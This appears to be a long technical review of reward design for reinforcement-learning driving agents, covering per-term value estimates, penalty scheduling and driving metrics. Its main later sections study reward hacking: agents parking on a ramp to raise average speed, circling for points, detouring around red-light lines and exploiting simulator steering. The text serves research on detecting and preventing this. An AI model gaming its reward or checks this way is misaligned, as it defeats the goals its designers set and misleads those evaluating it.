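MacGlashan and colleagues plot fractional influence in two ways. One is over a single drive, or in their case a single walk, which can show when a different term takes over. For a robot walking over obstacles, the progress term had more influence than the penalty for falling except at two points. At one, the robot was about to fall into a pit. After the other, it stood stuck in front of an obstacle, because the policy avoided the risk of a fall by standing still.

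Plotting the measure over training shows which terms matter at each stage. In the spacecraft task, the landing reward had little influence early on, while the crash penalty had a lot at first and less later. Three shaping terms, for position, angle and speed, kept a large share of the influence to the end, which MacGlashan and colleagues take as a possible sign of over-reliance on shaping. If a lane-centre term showed the same pattern in a driving agent, the developer could retrain the agent without it and compare the driving.

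### Predicted and collected reward

All of this depends on the accuracy of the estimates. A developer can check them by recording the critic's prediction for each term during a drive and comparing it with the reward the vehicle then collects from that term, discounted at the same rate. In the invented task with a discount factor of 0.99, the progress estimate at the start of a clean drive should be about 9.9, even though the progress curve shows 50.

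In the spacecraft task, this comparison revealed a missing input. Most predictions matched the collected rewards, but the landing prediction went flat after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before it gives the landing reward, and the agent's observation doesn't change during that time. The critic therefore could not predict how soon the reward would come. MacGlashan and colleagues added an input that counts the steps since the spacecraft stopped moving.

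To test the new input, they trained one critic with it and one without it on 2,000 recorded flights, then compared the critics' predictions over the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. Adding the input reduced the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation between predicted and actual values from 0.52 to 0.996.

A driving agent can have the same problem with a time limit. Suppose two vehicles in the invented task have reached 250 metres, one after 250 steps and the other after 900. At 10 m/s, the first can still earn 25 points for progress before time runs out, and the second only 10. If the observation leaves out the elapsed time, the critic has to give both vehicles the same estimate.

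Some errors are visible without any comparison, such as a positive prediction for a term that can only subtract points. In the spacecraft task, predictions for the crash term moved above and below zero once the agent had learned to land. MacGlashan and colleagues corrected this by capping the learning target at zero and penalising positive predictions, which made the estimates easier to interpret but did not improve the landings. They show the error with the buffer cut from a million steps to 20,000, where it was most pronounced, so it may be milder in normal training.

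In the invented task, a drive can have at most one collision, so the weighted collision estimate must lie between −20 and 0. An estimate of +3 or −30 is wrong whatever the vehicle does next.

### When a penalty keeps the agent from exploring

The two-legged robot shows most clearly how a reward term can hold back learning. A robot that moves at random is far more likely to fall than to walk forward, so it can learn to stand still. Early in training, the falling penalty had much more influence than the progress reward. In many episodes the robot did not move, and the critic predicted almost no progress from moving.

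MacGlashan and colleagues then started training the agent with a weight of 0.01 on the penalty for falling, and gradually raised it to 1. Across ten runs, this significantly increased the distance the agent covered during the first 200,000 updates. SAC-D eventually produced good policies without the schedule, so the benefit was faster learning.

Knox and colleagues suggested the same remedy for driving agents that stay parked under a heavy collision penalty. In the invented task with a penalty of 200, an agent that crashes halfway on half of its drives averages about −66, so it scores higher by parking. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty falls to 2 points and the same driving averages about +33. Under the full penalty, driving scores higher than parking only once the agent crashes on fewer than about 25 per cent of its drives, so the developer should keep the weight low until then.

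A component value function makes it easier to change a penalty's weight during training, because the critic estimates the penalty before weighting. When the weight changes, the old estimate remains valid for the current policy, and the new weight takes effect at the next policy update. A single critic for the total reward would first have to learn the new values.

Some evidence from simulated driving suggests that changing the reward weights during training helps. In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim (2026) train a PPO agent in five stages, with longer routes and stricter rules at each stage. The reward weights shift away from progress and towards route following, safety, smoothness and traffic rules. The agent reached its goal in all 20 test episodes on the longest routes. Removing either the staged routes or the changing weights lowered the success rate, and removing both reduced it to 55 per cent.

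This is stronger evidence for scheduling in general than for phasing in a collision penalty. The safety term in CORAL mainly rewards a suitable speed for the bend ahead, and collisions have a separate penalty that is not scheduled. Removing the agent's obstacle sensor made no measurable difference, which Saleem and Kim attribute to the static test environment. The test therefore provides little evidence about avoiding other traffic.

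### Racing and road driving

Racing agents are natural candidates for SAC-D. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) and *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) both use weighted sums of reward terms and train with a variant of SAC. Four of the researchers behind SAC-D co-wrote the second paper. Ma and colleagues have a language model write the reward and send it the reward's values at several points in training as feedback. These values do not measure which terms drive the agent's decisions.

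Most road-driving studies still give the critic a single weighted sum of the reward terms, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, although some use separate critics for different terms. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, is closer to MacGlashan and colleagues' approach. It trains a driving policy with PPO on nuPlan scenes, using a critic whose eight outputs add up to the total value. One output covers collisions and leaving the road, another reaching the goal, and the other six driving qualities such as comfort and lane position.

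A falling comfort estimate can mean a smoother ride, because of how DriveZero divides the reward among its six quality outputs. The reward is the product of six scores between 0 and 1, so, like the reward in *CaRL*, it has no unique split. DriveZero gives each output a share in proportion to how far its score falls short of 1. Suppose comfort scores 0.5, lane position scores 0.8 and the other four are perfect. The product is 0.4, of which comfort receives 0.29 and lane position 0.11. If comfort improves to 1, the product rises to 0.8, but lane position receives all of it. According to the DriveZero paper, this split exists only to give the critic structured targets.

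With PPO, such a critic estimates the value of situations rather than individual actions, so the influence formula does not apply. But DriveZero calculates a separate advantage for each of the critic's outputs and updates the policy with their sum. A developer could log these advantages to see which terms favoured the actions the vehicle took, though they are noisy and do not cover actions it did not take.

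*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses per-term advantages to change what a robot learns. When two reward terms push the policy in opposing directions, the algorithm removes the part of the lower-priority term's push that opposes the higher-priority term. This changes the trade-off between the terms, whereas CAGrad in SAC-D only affects how the critic learns.

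Researchers can also look inside the policy network for the effect of a reward term. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compares SAC driving agents trained on three different rewards in V-Max, using 50 recorded traffic scenes. The more navigation reward an agent received in training, the more attention its network gave to the points along the route, with a twofold difference between two of the agents. Attention measures how strongly the network draws on an input, but it does not show that the input changed the steering or braking.

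Another extension is to split each term's estimate by future time step, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) does. This would distinguish a collision risk in the next second from one much later in the drive, either of which could produce an estimate of −0.6.

### Why new weights require retraining

With component value functions, a developer can estimate the current policy's value under new reward weights without retraining, for example by doubling the collision estimate and recomputing the total. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that this total does not predict how the agent will drive after training on the new reward.

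In the original gap example, with a 2 per cent risk, the agent takes the gap, and its undiscounted collision estimate at the start of the drive is −0.4. Doubling the collision penalty changes this estimate to −0.8, but it also makes waiting the better choice. The reweighted estimates are wrong for both terms, because a retrained agent would wait, which would bring its collision estimate to 0 and increase its time penalty by about one point.

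A new reward term can also affect behaviour it does not target. In a separate experiment, the DriveZero team added a term for obeying red lights and retrained the policy. Violations fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, counting only scenes in which the recorded human driver had obeyed the light. But the overall driving score, which excludes red lights, fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points in all six test settings. An estimate of future red-light violations under the old policy could have revealed the problem, but the drop in the driving score appeared only after retraining.

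## When reward rises and driving gets worse

A reward curve can rise while the driving gets worse, because a reward only approximates what the designers want. The reward the agent learns from is called the proxy reward, and the measure of what the designers want is called the true reward. Driving has no agreed true reward, so researchers who study the gap between the two use a second, more carefully designed reward in place of the true one.

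### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that the designers did not want. Suppose the designers of the invented task think a collision should subtract 200 points, but the reward they wrote subtracts 20. The cautious policy from earlier, which follows slow traffic and never crashes, scores 40 under both versions. The table shows three ways more training could change this policy.

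| New behaviour | Proxy return | True return | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at 10 m/s, crashes halfway through 10 per cent of drives | 40.75 | 22.75 | Reward hacking |
| Drives at 10 m/s, crashes halfway through 30 per cent of drives | 32.25 | −21.75 | Poor learning |
| Drives at 10 m/s, never crashes, accelerates harshly on 30 steps | 44.4 | 44.4 | Accepted trade |

Poor learning lowers the curve, so the developer can see it. In an accepted trade, passengers get a rougher ride, but the drive is better overall by the designers' measure. Only reward hacking combines a rising curve with a falling true return. The diagnosis depends on what the designers want. If they meant 20 points, the policy that crashes on 10 per cent of its drives would also be an accepted trade.

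Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal version. Let *J*₁ and *J*₂ be a policy's average returns under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable if the available policies include a pair π and π′ for which

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

The slow policy and the one that crashes on 10 per cent of its drives are such a pair.

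Two rewards can rank every simple behaviour in the same order and still be hackable. The invented reward ranks a clean drive above idling and idling above a halfway crash, whether the collision penalty is 40 or 200. But as the earlier calculation showed, a policy that crashes halfway on half of its drives scores above idling when the penalty is 40 and below it when the penalty is 200.

Skalse and colleagues prove that such disagreements are almost unavoidable. If the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof relies on a return being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. For a finite list of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist, but a neural network in training is not limited to a short list.

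By this definition nearly every driving reward is hackable, so the label does little to distinguish one from another. It means that some increase in proxy reward would lower the true reward, whether or not training produces that increase. Knox and colleagues also object to the word "hacking", because it implies that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed reward. They prefer to call the flaw a learnable loophole.

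### The car that parked to speed up traffic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested when training finds such loopholes. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them with a separate true reward. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable.

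Pan and colleagues sort the flaws in their proxies into three kinds:

- **Misweighting.** The proxy has the right terms but the wrong weights, like the collision penalty of 20 instead of 200.
- **Ontological misspecification.** The proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of travel time.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy covers only part of the roads or the time. A city that measures speed only on highways, for example, may push congestion onto local streets.

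Their traffic simulator mixes a few cars controlled by the learned policy with cars that follow a standard model of human driving. The policy sets its cars' acceleration based on their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead and behind. In one road layout, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. In the other, one to four learned cars and 10 to 20 human-like ones pass through a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then one. The true reward favours short commutes and little acceleration.

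| Flaw in the traffic proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Penalty on lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

The clearest case is the highway merge, where the proxy reward was average speed. Policies with small networks merged their cars and slowed the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The highway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. The average commute became much longer because the people in the stopped cars were stuck on the ramp.

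In this invented example, average speed and average trip time both rise when a car parks on the ramp instead of merging. There are 20 cars on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and one car on the ramp. If it merges, the highway cars average 24 m/s and the merging car 20 m/s, so the overall average is 23.8 m/s and the average trip takes 42 seconds. If it parks, the highway cars average 27 m/s and the overall average rises to 25.7 m/s, even with the parked car counted as zero. After the car has been parked for ten minutes, the average trip time is 64 seconds and still growing.

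This agent's reward curve would show an improvement, and so would a per-term curve for speed. The problem would be immediately visible in how long the slowest car stands still.

### Where the sudden shifts appeared

Pan and colleagues call the sudden changes phase transitions. They found these transitions by comparing networks whose parameter counts differed by two to four orders of magnitude. Each point on those plots is a separately trained policy, and the horizontal axis is parameter count. The results therefore don't show that a single driving agent's true reward would collapse partway through training.

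Their evidence on training time comes from Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river. The proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. At first the proxy and true rewards rose together, but with further training the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell. The same could plausibly happen to a driving agent, though an Atari game is weak evidence of how soon or how sharply its true reward would fall. The overview of all nine proxies lists this one as causing no drop, so a proxy that looks safe across network sizes may still fail with longer training.

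In the traffic task, Pan and colleagues also varied how precisely the policy could control acceleration by rounding its commands to coarser or finer steps. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. A developer would see almost no difference between these agents' proxy reward curves.

These results matter most to a developer who designs a reward with a small, fast network and then trains a larger one with the same reward. If the small network behaves well, the larger one still may not, even if performance improved steadily over several intermediate sizes.

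### Why a strong correlation is not enough

Agents can hack a proxy even when it usually rises and falls with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two by scoring 30 drives or games from each of two checkpoints, one from the first 1 per cent of training and the one with the highest proxy reward. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive, and the agents hacked the reward anyway. The correlation was lower at the trained checkpoint than at the early one, but still high. It was negative only in the merging task with speed as the proxy. Pairs of proxy and true rewards with a very high correlation showed no hacking, so the correlation is still somewhat informative.

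In the invented task, the policy that crashes on 10 per cent of its drives has only two outcomes. A clean drive returns 45 under both rewards, and a halfway crash returns 2.5 under the proxy and −177.5 under the true reward. The correlation between proxy and true returns across this policy's drives is therefore exactly 1. Yet switching from slow driving to this policy raised the average proxy return by 0.75 and lowered the average true return by 17.25. The correlation misses this reward hacking because it compares drives by the same policy, and the hacking is a change from one policy to another. To detect it, the developer has to compare the average true return, or the driving measures that stand in for it, between checkpoints.

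### Detecting a hacking policy without the true reward

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a developer could spot a bad policy without access to the true reward. Their detectors compare an unknown policy with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable but not outstanding performance. In the traffic tasks, a detector runs the unknown policy for five drives and, every ten steps, compares the probabilities that the two policies give to the possible actions. It measures each difference with either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, then takes the mean or range of the results.

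The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50 per cent.

| Task and flaw | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
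| Merge, speed for commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60 per cent on at least one task. On the proxy that led cars to park on the ramp, both detectors that use the mean performed close to chance.

Even the better scores are based on few policies. The merge with misweighting has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so 81 per cent means 17 correct pairs. Pan and colleagues also report the F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies that the detector catches. None of the three detectors scores above 0.824 on this task, which is no better than flagging all ten policies. Flagging them all would make 70 per cent of alarms correct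 and catch every problematic policy, for a score of 2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.824.

The method also measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not whether the difference is harmful, so a policy that has learned to merge more skilfully would also look unusual. The detectors could help a developer decide which checkpoints to examine first, but a low score doesn't justify leaving a checkpoint unexamined.

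### Keeping the agent close to familiar driving

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, relative to a base policy such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy.

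Whether a policy counts as reward hacking therefore depends on which base it is compared with. In the invented task, the policy with a true return of 22.75 is hacking if the base is the slow policy, which returns 40, but not if the base is a parked car, which returns −10.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same merging problem and found that average speed correlated positively with the true reward under human-like driving, whereas Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues compared rewards at single moments under the base policy, while Pan and colleagues compared total rewards over whole drives under learned policies. The positive correlation explains why speed looked like a sensible proxy. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp permanently, so designers who picture normal traffic don't notice that the proxy fails in that case.

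Their remedy is to subtract a penalty when the agent strays from the base policy's usual situations. The agent maximises

*J*(π, proxy) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − *r*²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and *r* is its correlation with the true reward. The χ² divergence compares how much time the two policies spend in each situation, and with which actions. To calculate it, divide the square of the new policy's share by the base policy's share, add up the results and subtract 1.

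Suppose there are only two situations, standing on the ramp and everything else, and human drivers spend 0.1 per cent of their time in the first. The divergence is about 0.08 for a policy that spends 1 per cent of its time there. It is 0.5²/0.001 + 0.5²/0.999 − 1, or about 249, for one that spends half its time there.

This worked well in the traffic task. The table shows the median true return over five seeds, in thousands. Values closer to zero are better.

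| Policy | True return |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy without a penalty | −57.38 |
| Trained on the proxy, χ² penalty on actions alone | −1.29 |
| Trained on the proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on the proxy alone made the true return about 25 times worse than the base policy's. With the penalty on situations and actions, the agent closed 84 per cent of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. A penalty on actions alone achieved most of this improvement in traffic but helped much less with insulin dosing and pandemic policy.

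Two details make the result less useful in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward, but a developer would not normally have the true reward to choose by. Also, the variant that compares only situations and uses KL divergence has a good median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6 across seeds. A single run ending near −57 would be enough to produce that spread, so the penalty may have failed completely in one run out of five.

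Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train against the worst case. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy under the base policy, and look for the policy whose lowest return across all of them is highest. This leads to a guarantee. With both rewards rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and *g* as the gain in proxy return, the true return changes by at least

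*r* × *g* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *g*²).

With a correlation of 0.9, a policy that stands on the ramp 1 per cent of the time and gains 0.2 in proxy reward is guaranteed to improve true reward by about 0.09. A policy that stands there half the time and gains 2 in proxy reward could lose as much as 5.0 in true reward.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues across five environments. The guarantee is only as reliable as the assumed correlation, which a developer has to estimate without knowing the true reward. Another version of their method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, an assumption that suits driving. It returns the most damaging set of weights, which shows a developer which quantities the policy is most exposed to. However, it can't reveal problems with a quantity that is missing from the sum.

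### Circling to collect progress

Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers they surveyed. They suspect that developers notice such loopholes during trial and error and change the reward before publishing. The published vehicle cases are therefore probably milder than what developers see in practice.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, retells the best-known extreme case. An agent learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

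A car can do the same if its reward counts forward movement but ignores backward movement. Suppose the invented task had this flaw, and the vehicle drove two loops of a circle 250 metres in circumference, at 10 m/s, before setting off. Each loop would carry it forward along the route by the circle's diameter, about 80 metres, and then back. The two loops would earn 15.9 points for progress and lose 5 for time. If the vehicle then completed the route as usual, its return would be 55.9 instead of 45.

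The total reward and the progress curve both rise, and the share of completed routes stays at 100 per cent. But the progress term averages 65.9 on a route that offers only 50, so the earlier check of progress against distance shows that the reward counts some metres twice. Without that check, the clue is that drives take twice as long even though progress seems to improve. If the time limit were much longer, the agent would earn more by circling until time ran out than by arriving, and the share of completed routes would fall as well.

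### Hugging the centre of the track

Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car in a realistic rally game. They first tried a reward from earlier work, based on the car's speed *v* and the angle α between its heading and the road. It did not stop the car from sliding along the guard rail, since a rail runs in the same direction as the road. They then subtracted the distance *d* from the middle of the road:

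*R* = *v*(cos α − *d*).

The car quickly learned to stay in the middle, which is partly why it missed the best line through bends, along the inside. When the car points straight along the road and *d* is 0.5, the reward is half what it would be in the middle at the same speed. The car would have to drive twice as fast on the inside line to get the same reward.

Knox and colleagues count this as a learned loophole. Jaritz and colleagues say a second cause is that the network doesn't anticipate the road ahead. Removing the distance penalty therefore might not have produced a racing line. It would be reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition only if the car ended up slower than some base policy.

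The two faults look different on the curves. A car that slides along the rail can earn nearly full reward under the earlier formula, and only a count of impacts reveals the sliding. A car that hugs the centre produces a reward curve that rises and levels off, with a distance penalty close to zero. The task looks solved unless the developer compares the car's lap times with those of a car on a better line.

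Leaving a term out of the reward does not always make driving worse. Jaritz and colleagues did not penalise the car for hitting objects, but hits became rarer during training because each one slowed the car and so reduced its reward. The trained car still hit something 5.44 times per kilometre.

### Steering that no real car could do

Sometimes the reward is reasonable but the simulator allows something impossible. Dharna and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of reward hacking, because the developer usually has to repair the environment instead of the reward. Pan and colleagues found an example in Riverraid, where some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let them collect reward for staying alive.

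*Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes how its simulator lets the wheels flip from full left to full right between one time step and the next. A policy that exploits this in simulation makes a real car weave from side to side.

The weaving would not show up in the total reward during training, because the simulated car drives fast and avoids obstacles. A reward term for harsh acceleration might detect some of it, but only if the simulator models sideways forces properly. The direct check is to plot the largest change in steering angle per step against the largest change the real steering system can make in that time.

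Sivashangaran and colleagues addressed weaving by penalizing full steering reversals in the reward. A normal step gives up to 5 points, depending on the throttle, and a step with a full reversal gives −2. They detect a reversal by multiplying the previous and current steering commands, which run from −1 to +1, and checking whether the product is −1. Taken literally, this rule misses a flip from 0.99 to −0.99, whose product is about −0.98. They don't report that their policy steered this way, but a policy that did would weave without incurring the penalty.

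### Around the red light

Sisask and colleagues found an example of this at traffic lights. Their simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the road and subtracts reward when a vehicle touches the line during red. At junctions, the line covers only the lane that enters the junction. Some vehicles learned to avoid the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the line on red.

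The researchers discovered the behaviour when they tested the policy in CARLA, which has its own rule for red lights. They inspected 110 violations by one of their two networks and estimated that about 16 per cent, or roughly 18, were reward hacking. In the other 84 per cent, the vehicle had already crossed the line when the light turned red. The training rule allows this, but CARLA counts it as a violation if the vehicle has not yet fully entered the junction. A reader who saw only the CARLA figure would greatly overestimate how often the policy hacked the reward.

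The shape of the line may not be the whole explanation. Sisask and colleagues set out to reproduce Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system. Gigaflow had very few red-light violations in CARLA, even though its red-light reward was, as far as they know, very similar.

The policy also broke the rules at stop signs, but for a simpler reason. The map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers chose not to penalise crossing either kind of line. In 62 per cent of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the policy had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24 per cent it stopped to yield, but before or after the sign, and in 14 per cent it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The reward had no stop-sign term for the agent to exploit, and a developer can discover that kind of gap by reading the list of terms. The red-light term, by contrast, is on the list and has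 its own curve.

### Violations that a term does not register

A per-term curve plots the weight times the number of events the simulator registers, which may differ from the number that happen. Suppose vehicles at one checkpoint approach a red light 100 times, stop 90 times and drive over the line 10 times. With a weight of 1, the red-light term averages −0.1 per approach. At a later checkpoint, they stop 80 times and drive around the line 20 times, which the simulator doesn't register. The term's curve rises to zero, as if no vehicle ran the light, although vehicles now run it twice as often. The time penalty also shrinks because fewer vehicles wait.

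Training pushes the agent towards this outcome. Violations lower the return when they are registered but save time when they aren't, so the ones that remain are increasingly those that the term misses. A larger weight doesn't help, because the penalty for an unregistered violation is still zero. It also raises the penalty for crossing the line, which makes the detour more attractive by comparison.

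The checks from earlier sections also miss the detour. The logged terms still add up to the total, and a component value function for red lights would correctly predict a penalty of zero, because it learns from the same registered events. Other terms may reflect the behaviour. In the Tartu reward, the alignment term can subtract up to 0.025 per step when a vehicle faces the wrong way. If the simulator applies this term in the oncoming lane, a two-second detour loses at most 0.5 points, which is easy to miss in an average over thousands of drives.

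To find such violations, the developer needs a measurement that does not miss the same cases as the term, such as a count of all vehicles that enter the junction area on red from any lane. That measurement can still be wrong in its own way, as CARLA's rule was for most of the 110 violations. Sisask and colleagues could tell the two groups apart only by watching the drives.

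## Checking the curves against driving measures and example episodes

If a developer changes the reward between two runs, the returns no longer show which policy drives better. Suppose one run of the invented task uses the original collision penalty of 20, and its final policy crashes halfway through 10 per cent of its drives, giving an average return of 40.75. A second run uses a penalty of 200, and its final policy crashes halfway through 2 per cent of its drives, giving an average return of 0.98 × 45 − 0.02 × 177.5 = 40.55. The first curve ends slightly higher, although its policy crashes five times as often.

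Scoring both policies with one reward puts them on the same scale, but which policy scores higher can then depend on the reward chosen. In the earlier reward-hacking example, the slow policy that never crashes scores lower than the policy with the 10 per cent crash rate when the crash penalty is 20, and higher when it is 200. Driving measures such as collisions per kilometre do not depend on the reward weights, so they can be used to compare runs with different rewards.

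### Common driving measures

| Measure | Definition | What a reader can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Route completion | Share of the route covered | How the vehicle drove |
| CARLA driving score | Route completion times a factor that shrinks with each infraction | Whether a low score comes from crashes or wrong turns |
| nuPlan closed-loop score | Weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, or zero after a serious failure such as a collision | How bad the failure was |
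| At-fault collision rate | Share of drives in which the vehicle caused a collision | How many collisions the fault rule excused |
| Distance per collision | Total distance divided by the number of collisions | How severe the collisions were and how difficult the roads |

A combined score has the same weakness as a total reward. In one experiment, *CaRL* gave the policy a wider but coarser view of its surroundings and showed it the planned route only inside junctions. The driving score fell from 41 to 31 because the policy took more wrong turns, which reduced route completion from 94 to 63 per cent. The lower score hid a drop in the rate of collisions with vehicles, from 1.41 to 0.91.

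Collision counts depend on how fault is assigned. CARLA counts a rear-end collision against the agent even when another car drives into it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* counts a hit from behind against the agent only if it was changing lanes, and never counts a collision against a vehicle that is standing still at the moment of contact. A policy that stops for no reason in fast traffic could therefore be hit from behind and still have no at-fault collisions. Logging all collisions alongside the at-fault ones would reveal this problem.

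The rates also depend on how they are averaged and which vehicles are counted. Cornelisse and colleagues mostly average over scenes, so one vehicle that collides gives a rate of 50 per cent in a scene of two vehicles and 10 per cent in a scene of ten. They also note that many vehicles in their scenes start right next to their goals and only have to stay there. Leaving out these easy cases lowers the goal rate on the training scenes from 99.84 to 99.40 per cent and raises the off-road rate from 0.26 to 0.6 per cent.

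Scoring recorded human drives can reveal such distortions. Sisask and colleagues list an off-road rate of 0.32 per cent for the human drivers in Waymax, a simulator based on traffic recorded by Waymo, so a policy at that level may have no real fault left to fix. On nuPlan, the recorded human drives score 93.5 when the other vehicles also follow their recordings, but only 80.3 when the other vehicles react. The score probably drops because a replayed car cannot respond to traffic that departs from the recording, so a policy that beats 80.3 hasn't necessarily beaten a human driver.

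California requires companies running road tests to report miles per disengagement, the average distance between moments when the automation switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that when safety drivers intervene early, they lower this figure but raise miles per collision by preventing collisions. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend reading the two figures together.

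### One main reward term against many

*CaRL* uses driving measures to compare two very different rewards. The first, from an older CARLA planner called Roach, adds up terms for speed, position and orientation, each based on how closely the vehicle matches what a hand-written driving rule would do. The second is the route-completion reward described earlier. A whole route is worth 100 points, so a vehicle can't collect more by waiting or circling. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 point.

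By these numbers, the second reward fails the crash-or-idle test, because a parked vehicle gets 0 and one that drives well until it crashes halfway gets 50 − 1 = 49. *CaRL* keeps the penalty small on purpose, so that an agent early in training does not lose reward by starting to drive. The final policy still collides much less than Roach, because the agent loses the reward for the rest of the route whenever it crashes.

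The main experiment varies the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps the algorithm averages over in each network update. The table gives the CARLA driving score and its standard deviation over five seeds.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many terms | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| *CaRL*, route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

A developer who tested only the smaller size would have chosen the Roach reward. With the larger size, agents trained on the Roach reward stopped driving on many routes. A stationary vehicle still earns good position and orientation rewards, so its return can look reasonable even when its driving score is close to zero. By the end of training, the policy had started to accelerate but could not yet steer.

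The paper suggests that averaging over more steps removes randomness that would otherwise push the policy out of such a trap. The larger mini-batch probably also meant a quarter as many updates from the same amount of driving, so slow learning could partly explain the result. But the policy trained with the route-completion reward improved despite the same reduction in updates.

The best results of the two rewards, 38 and 34, are hard to tell apart because, with five seeds each, the standard error of the difference is √(3²/5 + 7²/5), or about 3.4 points. The stronger argument for the simple reward is that it keeps working with large mini-batches, which let many simulators collect driving data in parallel. When the researchers increased training from 10 million to 300 million steps and the mini-batch from 1,024 to 16,384, the driving score rose from 31 to 64.

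They then compared the larger *CaRL* policy with other planners on 36 CARLA routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 staged hazards:

| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completion | Vehicle collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% | 0.18 |
| *CaRL* | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% | 0.36 |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% | 0.43 |
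| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% | 2.55 |

The reward is only partly responsible for *CaRL*'s 42-point lead over Roach, because *CaRL* also trained on thirty times as much driving, with a wider view and a modified network. PDM-Lite has an advantage too, since it receives information from the simulator about which hazard is coming. The driving score also favours *CaRL* because it closely resembles *CaRL*'s reward. Collision rates give a more independent comparison with Roach, whose rate is nearly seven times as high as *CaRL*'s.

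On 1,118 nuPlan scenes, *CaRL* scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic. The best earlier learned planner in the comparison scored 89.6 and 82.7, and PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 92.8 and 92.1. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* argues from results like these that the nuPlan scenes hardly test interaction with other drivers, because lane following with collision checks is enough for a high score.

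Even a single method can have returns on different scales in different simulators. A nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds whether or not the vehicle has finished its route, so *CaRL* adds a constant bonus per step in nuPlan to give the agent a reason to keep avoiding collisions. Its nuPlan and CARLA returns are therefore not comparable.

### Simple and complex rewards in unfamiliar traffic

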